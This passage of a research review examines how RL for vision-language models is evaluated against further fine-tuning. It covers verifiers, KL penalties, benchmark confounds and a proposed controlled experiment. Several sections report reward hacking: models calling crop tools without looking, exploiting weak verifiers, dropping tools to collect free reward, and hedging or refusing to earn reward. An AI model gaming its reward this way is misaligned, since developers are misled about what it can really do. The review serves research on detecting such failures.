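Some VLMs can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V\*, a benchmark about small objects in large images. Only 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop that showed any object the question was about, according to GPT-4o.

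Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced each crop with a random part of the same image. DeepEyes scored 83.8% on V\* with random crops and 83.3% with its own, so its choice of crops did not improve its score. The researchers classify 72.8% of DeepEyes's attempts as "calling without looking".

Qwen3-VL-8B gets almost the same figure, 70.7%, but random crops lowered its accuracy from 91.1% to 30.4%, partly because it kept calling the crop tool until it reached the limit. The label also covers cases where a model's confidence was already high before it called the tool, which was the main reason the label applied to Qwen3-VL-8B. Those calls waste computation but are not necessarily reward hacking. Wang, Peng and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the final answer causes the problem, and say that confirming this would require matched training runs with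 different rewards.

Rewarding tool use directly can create new loopholes. *S1-VL* (2026) initially gave a perfect tool score to answers that used no tools, and the model stopped using them. Changing the score to zero for no calls, full marks for one call and less for additional calls solved the problem. In *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), by contrast, a model trained without penalties for excessive tool use kept calling tools to collect more reward. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a simple bonus for calling a tool mainly changed how often the model called it and did not bring sustained improvement on questions the model got wrong without the tool.

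Hou and colleagues instead rewarded crops that contained useful evidence. Their judge received only the question and the crop, so the model couldn't earn this reward by describing evidence that wasn't there. This raised the average score from 67.5% to 69.7% on perception and from 51.2% to 54.2% on reasoning, compared with rewarding accuracy alone. The model also produced relevant crops more often than DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner.

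### Better verifiers

The clearest evidence that better verifiers help comes from work on text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak verifier, which agreed with a panel of stronger judges 76% to 82% of the time, with a strong one that agreed 92% of the time. On a medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training.

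A verifier that is highly accurate on a fixed test can still fail in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small verifier for mathematics did well on such a test, but after about 450 updates its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts and the policy's accuracy fell. Verifiers that see images can fail too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM judged from images whether a control agent had completed an assembly task. The VLM's reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

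One weak verifier can also damage unrelated skills. When the GLM team trained a model on many kinds of task at once, the model exploited a weak verifier for questions about several images. After update 150, its scores on science and mathematics benchmarks dropped sharply, although the verifier for those subjects was good. The team's remedies include a separate verifier for each kind of task, unit tests for each verifier, and markers around the final answer so that only the answer is compared with the reference.

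A finer-grained verifier can penalise a false remark without penalising the whole answer. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) lowers the advantage only for tokens its verifier identifies as hallucinated. The hallucination rate fell during training and then levelled off, which the paper presents as evidence that the policy wasn't deceiving the verifier. If the rate comes from the verifier, though, it doesn't count false statements that the verifier misses.

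Sometimes the model needs more SFT before RL. In *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a VLM trained with GRPO alone on a face recognition task named a politician, retracted the name and kept correcting itself. SFT on suitable refusals curbed this by giving the model a way to decline.

### Length costs, KL penalties and early stopping

A length penalty works when the model exploits the reward by saying too much, as with the extra boxes in VLM-R1 or the longer answers in LLaVA-RLHF. In the answer-or-refuse task, the exploit is a short refusal, so a length penalty strengthens the incentive to refuse.

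KL penalties offer limited protection against reward hacking. Yao and colleagues used one with $\beta = 0.04$ throughout and still saw hacking. In VLM-R1, the model's output grew most without a KL penalty, but the flawed reward produced overlong answers even with one. A text model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) learned to avoid committing to answers on legal questions. Between updates 15 and 45, its accuracy fell from 50% to 33% while its measured KL divergence stayed below 0.01, so a model can learn a harmful habit without moving far from where it started. A stronger penalty can also hold back the model's abilities, which is why the GLM team removed theirs.

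Early stopping can preserve the best checkpoint, but only if developers measure quality separately from the training reward. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. No fixed stopping point would suit every run, since the damage appeared within 45 updates in *Better Call Reward* and only after about 450 in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Preventing a hack may also be easier than undoing it, as with Xu's penalty on visual shortcuts. Stopping early cannot help if the reward is wrong from the start. With the outcome-only reward, the quality of Yao and colleagues' 2B model declined steadily as its reward rose, so the best checkpoint was the SFT model.

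## What makes comparisons with fine-tuning alone misleading?

When researchers compare an SFT model with the same model after RL, the two usually differ in several ways at once. The RL model has trained for longer, often on extra questions, and its reward may carry information from captions, people or a stronger model. Researchers may also read or grade its answers differently. Each of these differences can raise its score even if trial and error added nothing.

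A third model helps to separate the effects. Let $s_{\text{SFT}}$ and $s_{\text{RL}}$ be the scores before and after RL, and let $s_{\text{SFT+}}$ be the score of the same SFT model after more SFT on the same questions. Then

$$s_{\text{RL}} - s_{\text{SFT}} = (s_{\text{RL}} - s_{\text{SFT+}}) + (s_{\text{SFT+}} - s_{\text{SFT}})$$

Papers often report only the gain from RL over the original SFT model, which includes the benefit of training more. The gap between RL and further SFT, $s_{\text{RL}} - s_{\text{SFT+}}$, is closer to what RL itself adds. In the RLHF-V project, a round of ordinary fine-tuning accounted for half of the drop in hallucination.

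### Information that only the RL model receives

Comparisons with fine-tuning alone are biased towards RL when the RL model learns from information that the fine-tuned model didn't receive. DPO learns from rejected answers as well as preferred ones, and a reward model can pass on knowledge from people, captions or a stronger model. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, for example, received captions that its SFT baseline did not. Researchers can control for this by giving the fine-tuned model the same information in a form it can learn from.

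*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) applied this control to a new RL method for VLMs. GPT wrote five statements about each image and labelled them correct or incorrect, and the method uses them to reward the model for relying on the image. To test whether the statements helped only as extra data, the team turned them into 30,000 ordinary training examples and ran plain GRPO. The score rose only from 49.0 to 49.3, so the extra examples alone explain little of the method's gain. SFT on the same statements would have tested whether the model could learn more from them by imitation.

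### Equalising the preference datasets

By 2024, several projects had reported gains from preference training, but each used its own data and often its own base model and algorithm. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) removed some of these differences by training one model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, with DPO on three public datasets, first on the full sets and then on 5,000 random pairs from each.

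In VLFeedback, GPT-4V ranks answers from 12 VLMs. POVID pairs answers from LLaVA's SFT data with corrupted copies, and RLHF-V pairs model answers with human corrections. The MMHal-Bench scores below come from a modified version in which the judge, GPT-4o, receives the image.

| Preference data | LLaVA-Bench: full set | LLaVA-Bench: 5,000 pairs | MMHal-Bench: full set | MMHal-Bench: 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
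| None | 80.9 | 80.9 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| VLFeedback (80,000 pairs) | 90.6 | 83.1 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| POVID (17,000 pairs) | 78.1 | 81.9 | 3.07 | 2.93 |
| RLHF-V (5,700 pairs) | 70.6 | 72.1 | 3.26 | 3.35 |

VLFeedback's lead over POVID on LLaVA-Bench shrank from 12.5 points to 1.2 once the datasets were the same size. Much of the original lead therefore came from VLFeedback's larger size rather than its quality.

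On LLaVA-Bench, the model trained on all of VLFeedback also outscored the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, which had not been trained on that data. About 37% of VLFeedback's answers came from GPT-4V, and Amirloo and colleagues suggest that learning from highly ranked answers helps in much the way distillation does. If so, SFT on the preferred answers might have produced much of the same gain.

A narrower test in the same paper complicates this explanation. The preferred answers came from either GPT-4V or LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is weaker than the model being trained, and GPT-4 inserted errors into them to make the rejected answers. Using the stronger model's answers brought no visible benefit. Training on GPT-4V's answers gave 86.8 on LLaVA-Bench, and training on LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers gave 88.6.

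Stronger models still helped in other ways, because GPT-4V had picked out the weaker model's best answers and GPT-4 had written the errors. Amirloo and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's errors with ones the trained model made when most of the image was hidden from it. The LLaVA-Bench score fell from 88.6 to 86.7 and the MMHal-Bench score from 3.01 to 2.87. About three-quarters of the LLaVA-Bench gain and half of the MMHal-Bench gain remained, so most of the improvement on LLaVA-Bench did not depend on GPT-4 writing the errors.

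Their main experiments did not include SFT on the preferred answers alone, so they can't separate imitation from learning by comparison. Song and colleagues later filled this gap by comparing SFT with DPO. Others compared SFT with RL on the same questions, but often kept nothing else the same between the two methods.

### Unequal data and computation

An RL model trained on more varied questions can do better for that reason alone. The published Vision-R1 model had trained only on mathematics, so *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) trained a new version on its own 47,000 examples. The paper's method then scored 52.2%, against 50.7% for the new version of Vision-R1.

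Matching the questions doesn't match the computation. Training on one answer costs about as much as three forward passes through the model, since the backward pass costs about two. GRPO with a KL penalty also has to generate the answer and run it through the reference model, so each answer costs about five. In Yu and colleagues' main comparison, SFT processed about 150,000 answers, counting repeats, and GRPO about 600,000. If the answers were equally long, GRPO used roughly

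$$\frac{600{,}000 \times 5}{150{,}000 \times 3} \approx 6.7$$

times as much computation. This favours RL, but repeating the same SFT examples to use up the difference can make SFT look worse than it is.

*Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (Ma, Chern and colleagues, 2025) may underestimate how well SFT can perform. It gave SFT and RL the same 30 passes through 5,000 mathematics problems. SFT imitated the same textbook solutions on every pass, while RL generated new answers. Averaged over all passes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 15.0% on the test problems with SFT, compared with 28.0% before training. Such a large drop suggests the SFT run was badly overtrained. A fairer comparison would plot accuracy against computation for each method and use SFT's best point within the budget.

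### A baseline that has already had RL

Many studies start from a released model and treat it as the SFT baseline. But Qwen3-VL's developers, for example, had already trained it with SFT, distillation and RL. Adding GRPO to it measures the value of more RL, which may be small if the earlier RL already produced the easy gains. The comparison would then understate RL's benefit, but it could also overstate it, because adding SFT may undo some of what the model learned from the earlier RL.

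*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that, in text models, the effects of earlier alignment training are hard to separate from those of new training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), also about text, avoids this problem by starting from checkpoints that have had no RL, including an SFT-only release of Tülu 3. It warns that when a developer has already tuned a model to balance many abilities, a gain on one chat benchmark can hide losses elsewhere. VLM researchers who can't get an SFT-only checkpoint can make their own, as Song and colleagues did.

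### An SFT baseline nobody tuned

How much a model forgets during SFT depends strongly on the learning rate, so a new method can look good simply because the SFT baseline used a bad one. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a clear example from text models. Its method, PSFT, is a form of SFT that clips updates much as PPO does.

| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
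|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 73.9 |
| SFT, learning rate $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 22.1 | 54.4 |
| SFT, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 21.3 | 68.9 |
| PSFT, learning rate $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 22.5 | 71.3 |

Lowering SFT's learning rate reduced its mathematics score by less than a point and narrowed the lead of the new method, PSFT, on IFEval from 16.9 points to 2.5. Testing SFT only at the higher rate would have greatly overstated PSFT's advantage.

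A fair comparison requires tuning every method equally hard. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), another text study, went further and tried the competing method at five or six learning rates while running its own method once. Ma and colleagues report only one learning rate for SFT. Uneven tuning can also put RL at a disadvantage. Amirloo and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths for DPO but list only one learning rate for PPO, so their finding that PPO didn't reliably beat DPO is weak evidence against PPO.

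The length of SFT also matters. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of text models, reports that too little SFT produces a weak model, but too much can make a poor starting point for RL. The best checkpoint for SFT alone may therefore not be the best one from which to start RL. Researchers could report both the best SFT-only model and the checkpoint from which RL started.

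The SFT examples may also need improvement. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that ordinary SFT can generalise as well as RL, or better, with suitable data. If the examples are very uniform, a weak SFT result may be due more to them than to SFT itself.

### Right answers that the grader misses

Benchmark software usually has to extract the answer from a model's longer response. If RL teaches the model to put its answer where the software can find it, the score rises even when the answers are no better.

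Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in text models. In one example, the model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before RL and with a B inside a box command after it. Software that read only boxes marked the original answer wrong and the new one right. Lyu took stored outputs from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after RL, and graded them again with software that accepted either form. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so

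$$\frac{22.5 - 4.0}{22.5} \approx 82\%$$

of it came from format. When language models read the responses instead, the figure was 77%. Even with a prompt that asked for a box, it was 79%. But in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

Lyu's pairs had no SFT between the base model and RL. Further SFT would usually teach the same format, so comparing it with RL should largely avoid this bias.

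In VLM studies, too, some of the gain from RL may come from learning the answer format. Chen, Tu and colleagues gave no reward when their software couldn't extract an answer, so their RL also taught the model the answer format. In Ye and colleagues' Geometry3K tests, the software couldn't extract an answer from the untrained 3-billion-parameter model on 104 of 601 questions. Those questions accounted for about 30% of the gain from RL with real diagrams. Ye and colleagues caution that such a split doesn't measure the share due to format, because the model might have got those questions wrong anyway. If its unreadable answers had been right as often as its readable ones, counting them would have removed about 15% of the gain.

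Yu and colleagues used a language model to find the untrained models' answers, which guards against this bias, and they applied the same extraction rule to their SFT and RL models. Regrading all stored outputs with one flexible extractor is an easy check because it needs no new training.

### Length and shared judges

Answer length can bias a comparison in either direction, because a judge may prefer longer answers and shorter ones can avoid errors. Of the three full datasets that Amirloo and colleagues used for training, RLHF-V gave the best score on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination benchmark. But the share of known objects that the model mentioned in its captions fell from 68.1% to 64.3%, and its LLaVA-Bench score fell by ten points. Reporting only the hallucination score would have hidden both declines.

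The measured effect of training can also depend on whether the judge can check extra detail. The original MMHal-Bench judge receives only text, and Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with it on 21 of 96 questions when they checked by hand. One of their methods, Mixed-DPO, combines fixed pairs with new ones that the current model writes and a larger VLM ranks. After this training, the model's score fell from 2.95 to 2.83 under the original judge but rose from 2.75 to 3.10 under GPT-4o, which received the images.

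Using the same judge model, or a closely related one, for both training and testing favours RL. The trained model learns to produce answers that the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong, which raises its test score. Amirloo and colleagues' results with VLFeedback fit this pattern. GPT-4V ranked the training answers and GPT-4 graded LLaVA-Bench, where the score rose by almost ten points. After the same training, accuracy fell by 4.6 points on POPE and by nearly two on each of two other tests with fixed answers. These drops could also come from training on long answers, which can hurt performance on questions that need short ones. Having people or an unrelated model grade the same outputs would help distinguish the two explanations.

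Fixed labels also contain errors. Amirloo and colleagues examined 100 POPE answers marked wrong and found that the label was incorrect or disputable in about 20. Such errors can hide real differences between good models.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

A model's test score fluctuates during training, so reporting the highest score makes some of that fluctuation look like progress. Ma and colleagues show how much this can matter by giving both the average score over all passes and the score from the best single pass, each averaged over three runs.

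| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before | Average pass | Best pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on 5,000 mathematics problems | 28.0 | 31.8 | 38.3 |
| SFT on the same problems | 28.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| RL on Geometry3K | 40.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 |

RL's gain on the mathematics problems is 3.8 points by one measure and 10.3 by the other. The average understates the finished model's performance because it includes early passes, while the best pass overstates it, especially on a test of only 100 problems. Researchers can avoid both biases by choosing a checkpoint on separate validation questions and then testing it once.

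The choice of SFT checkpoint also affects the comparison. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that text models' accuracy outside the training task peaked early in SFT. Comparing RL with the last SFT checkpoint can therefore make RL appear to recover abilities that stopping SFT earlier would have kept.

### Too few runs

Changing the random seed changes the order of the questions and which answers the model samples, so scores vary between runs, more on some tests than on others. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), three DAPO runs with Qwen3.5-9B averaged between 84.2% and 84.8% over 14 benchmarks. Ye and colleagues' three runs with real Geometry3K diagrams scored 39.8%, 41.9% and 42.3% on that benchmark alone. In *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), two GRPO runs differed by 1.6 points on Geometry3K but only 0.2 on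 an average of other tests.

If separate runs have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and each method gets $n$ of them, the standard error of the difference between the methods is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

Ye and colleagues' three scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With one run per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be 1.9 points, so a two-point lead on Geometry3K would mean little. An average over many benchmarks is steadier. The 14-benchmark study's new method beat DAPO with all three seeds, but the 95% confidence interval for its 3.2-point lead still ran from 1.6 to 4.7 points.

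Rerunning a model's evaluation without retraining it misses most of the uncertainty in a comparison between models. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times with different seeds and found standard deviations below half a point. It warns against using these figures to compare models, because the larger uncertainty comes from which questions the benchmark includes. Researchers need both repeated training runs and a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of questions.

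### Questions the model has already learned

If a benchmark's questions appeared in a model's pretraining data, RL may improve the score by making the model recall them more reliably. The clearest evidence comes from text-only models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

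*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards did not help a Llama model in the same way. It also argues that Qwen's starting score was probably too low because the test used a chat format the base model hadn't learned. *Checking the Checkers* lists two more possible causes, which are the model's general strength and PPO-style clipping that reinforces behaviors the model already has. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of another text model, OLMo-2, learned different amounts from the same answers with the same random rewards. A random-reward result for one model therefore can't replace a test on another.

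Random rewards behave inconsistently in VLMs as well. *TTRV* (2025) reports that the gains researchers had seen from random rewards with Qwen models did not appear with InternVL. Leakage in VLMs is harder to establish. On *ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models look at all the images they receive, at least a dozen models that other teams had trained further from Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored within a point of the original, so their gains on older benchmarks may partly reflect familiar questions. Those gains may equally reflect skills that *ASTERISM* doesn't test.

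Testing on questions written after the model's release is the best protection against memorisation. Comparing against an SFT run from the same checkpoint also helps, because both runs start with the same memorised material.

### What existing comparisons matched

| Comparison | Matched | Left unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, SFT before and after PPO | Starting model, tests | Amount of training; human comparisons and captions in the reward |
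| Amirloo and colleagues, three preference datasets | Starting model, DPO, number of pairs | Images, questions and authors of the answers; no SFT run in the main experiments |
| Song and colleagues, SFT and DPO | Starting model, images, questions, preferred answers | Rejected answers, which only DPO used |
| Ma and colleagues, SFT and RL | Starting model, questions, passes, three runs each | Textbook solutions, computation, tuning of SFT |
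| Yu and colleagues, SFT and RL | Starting models, source of the questions | 50,000 solutions against 30,000 questions; learning rate, batch size, passes, computation |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues, SFT and RL | Starting model, questions | Written solutions, length of reasoning |
| Chu and colleagues, SFT and PPO | SFT checkpoint, computation | Feedback and retries, variety of SFT examples |
| Lai and colleagues, forgetting | Starting model, order of tasks | Learning rate, how well each method learned the new tasks |
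| Zhang, Dong and colleagues, forgetting | Starting model, task; in one SFT run, answers from GRPO | Learning rate, cost of the GRPO run that supplied the answers |
| Lu and colleagues, filtered SFT and GRPO | Starting model, original training set | Number of examples after filtering, source of the answers |
| Ye and colleagues, real and blank images | Starting model, questions, reward rule, updates | Reward earned by the blank runs on plots; no SFT run |

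No study in the table matches every condition, and each addresses a different question. All eleven rely on benchmarks or model judges for their main results, so they provide little direct evidence about human preference.

### A fair test

A better experiment would start from one SFT checkpoint with no earlier RL and train six copies on the same questions. Half the questions could have checkable answers and half could require descriptions, with one fixed scorer for each kind. Researchers would sample eight answers to each question from the starting model and use them for both the second SFT run and DPO.

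| Copy | Training | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further SFT | Reference answers | Starting model | More training and new questions |
| SFT on its own best answers | Highest-scored of the eight samples | Further SFT | Learning from the model's own scored answers instead of reference answers |
| DPO | Highest- and lowest-scored of the eight samples | SFT on its own best answers | Mainly the value of rejected answers |
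| On-policy RL | New answers at every update, with the same scorer | DPO | Mainly the value of new samples |
| RL with random rewards | The same, but a coin flip replaces the score | On-policy RL | Information in the reward |
| RL with blank images | The same, but a grey canvas replaces each picture | On-policy RL | What the model learned from the pictures |

Moving from DPO to on-policy RL changes the loss as well as the source of the samples. An extra DPO run using new preference pairs sampled from the model as it trains would separate the effect of new samples from the effect of the algorithm.

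Comparing on-policy RL with SFT on the model's own best answers is especially useful because both use the same scorer. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B, a text-only model that wrote programs to answer questions about images. SFT on high-scoring programs from the RL run reached 38.3% on a test of 3D reasoning and 64.5% on a test of spatial reasoning for robots, while RL reached 44.0% and 69.5%. On counting, the gap was only 1.4 points. RL therefore seems to have done more than collect good answers for the model to imitate, but this remains to be tested on a VLM trained end to end.

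With random rewards, GRPO's average advantage for any given answer is zero because the reward doesn't depend on the answer, so a consistent gain would have to come from something else, such as clipping. The random reward should also replace any formatting reward, or the run will still teach the model the answer format. The blank-image run needs questions that a model can sometimes answer from the text, or the model will earn almost no reward, as in Ye and colleagues' plot experiment. Repeating the test with a second model family would guard against results peculiar to Qwen.

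Every copy should get the same total computation, including what is used to sample and score answers. The team should also try the same number of settings for each copy, varying at least the learning rate and length of training. They should choose the settings on validation questions that cover both the new tasks and older abilities, then train each copy again with new seeds. If runs vary as much as Ye and colleagues' did, the team could reliably detect a difference of about three points with three runs per method, or about two points with five.

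For the human part of the test, raters would compare final answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. The team should first remove reasoning and special tags, which could reveal the model. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power takes about 780 comparisons, ideally on different images and spread over several runs. The team should record the length of every answer and report the win rate both overall and among pairs of similar length. Raters should also mark false statements separately, so that a preference for detail isn't mistaken for accuracy.

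Comparing six methods with five final runs each takes 30 training runs, not counting tuning. A team that can run only three methods should keep further SFT, SFT on the model's own best answers, and on-policy RL. These three wouldn't show what rejected answers and images contribute, but they would show whether RL beats further SFT and whether imitating the model's own best answers is enough to explain the gain.
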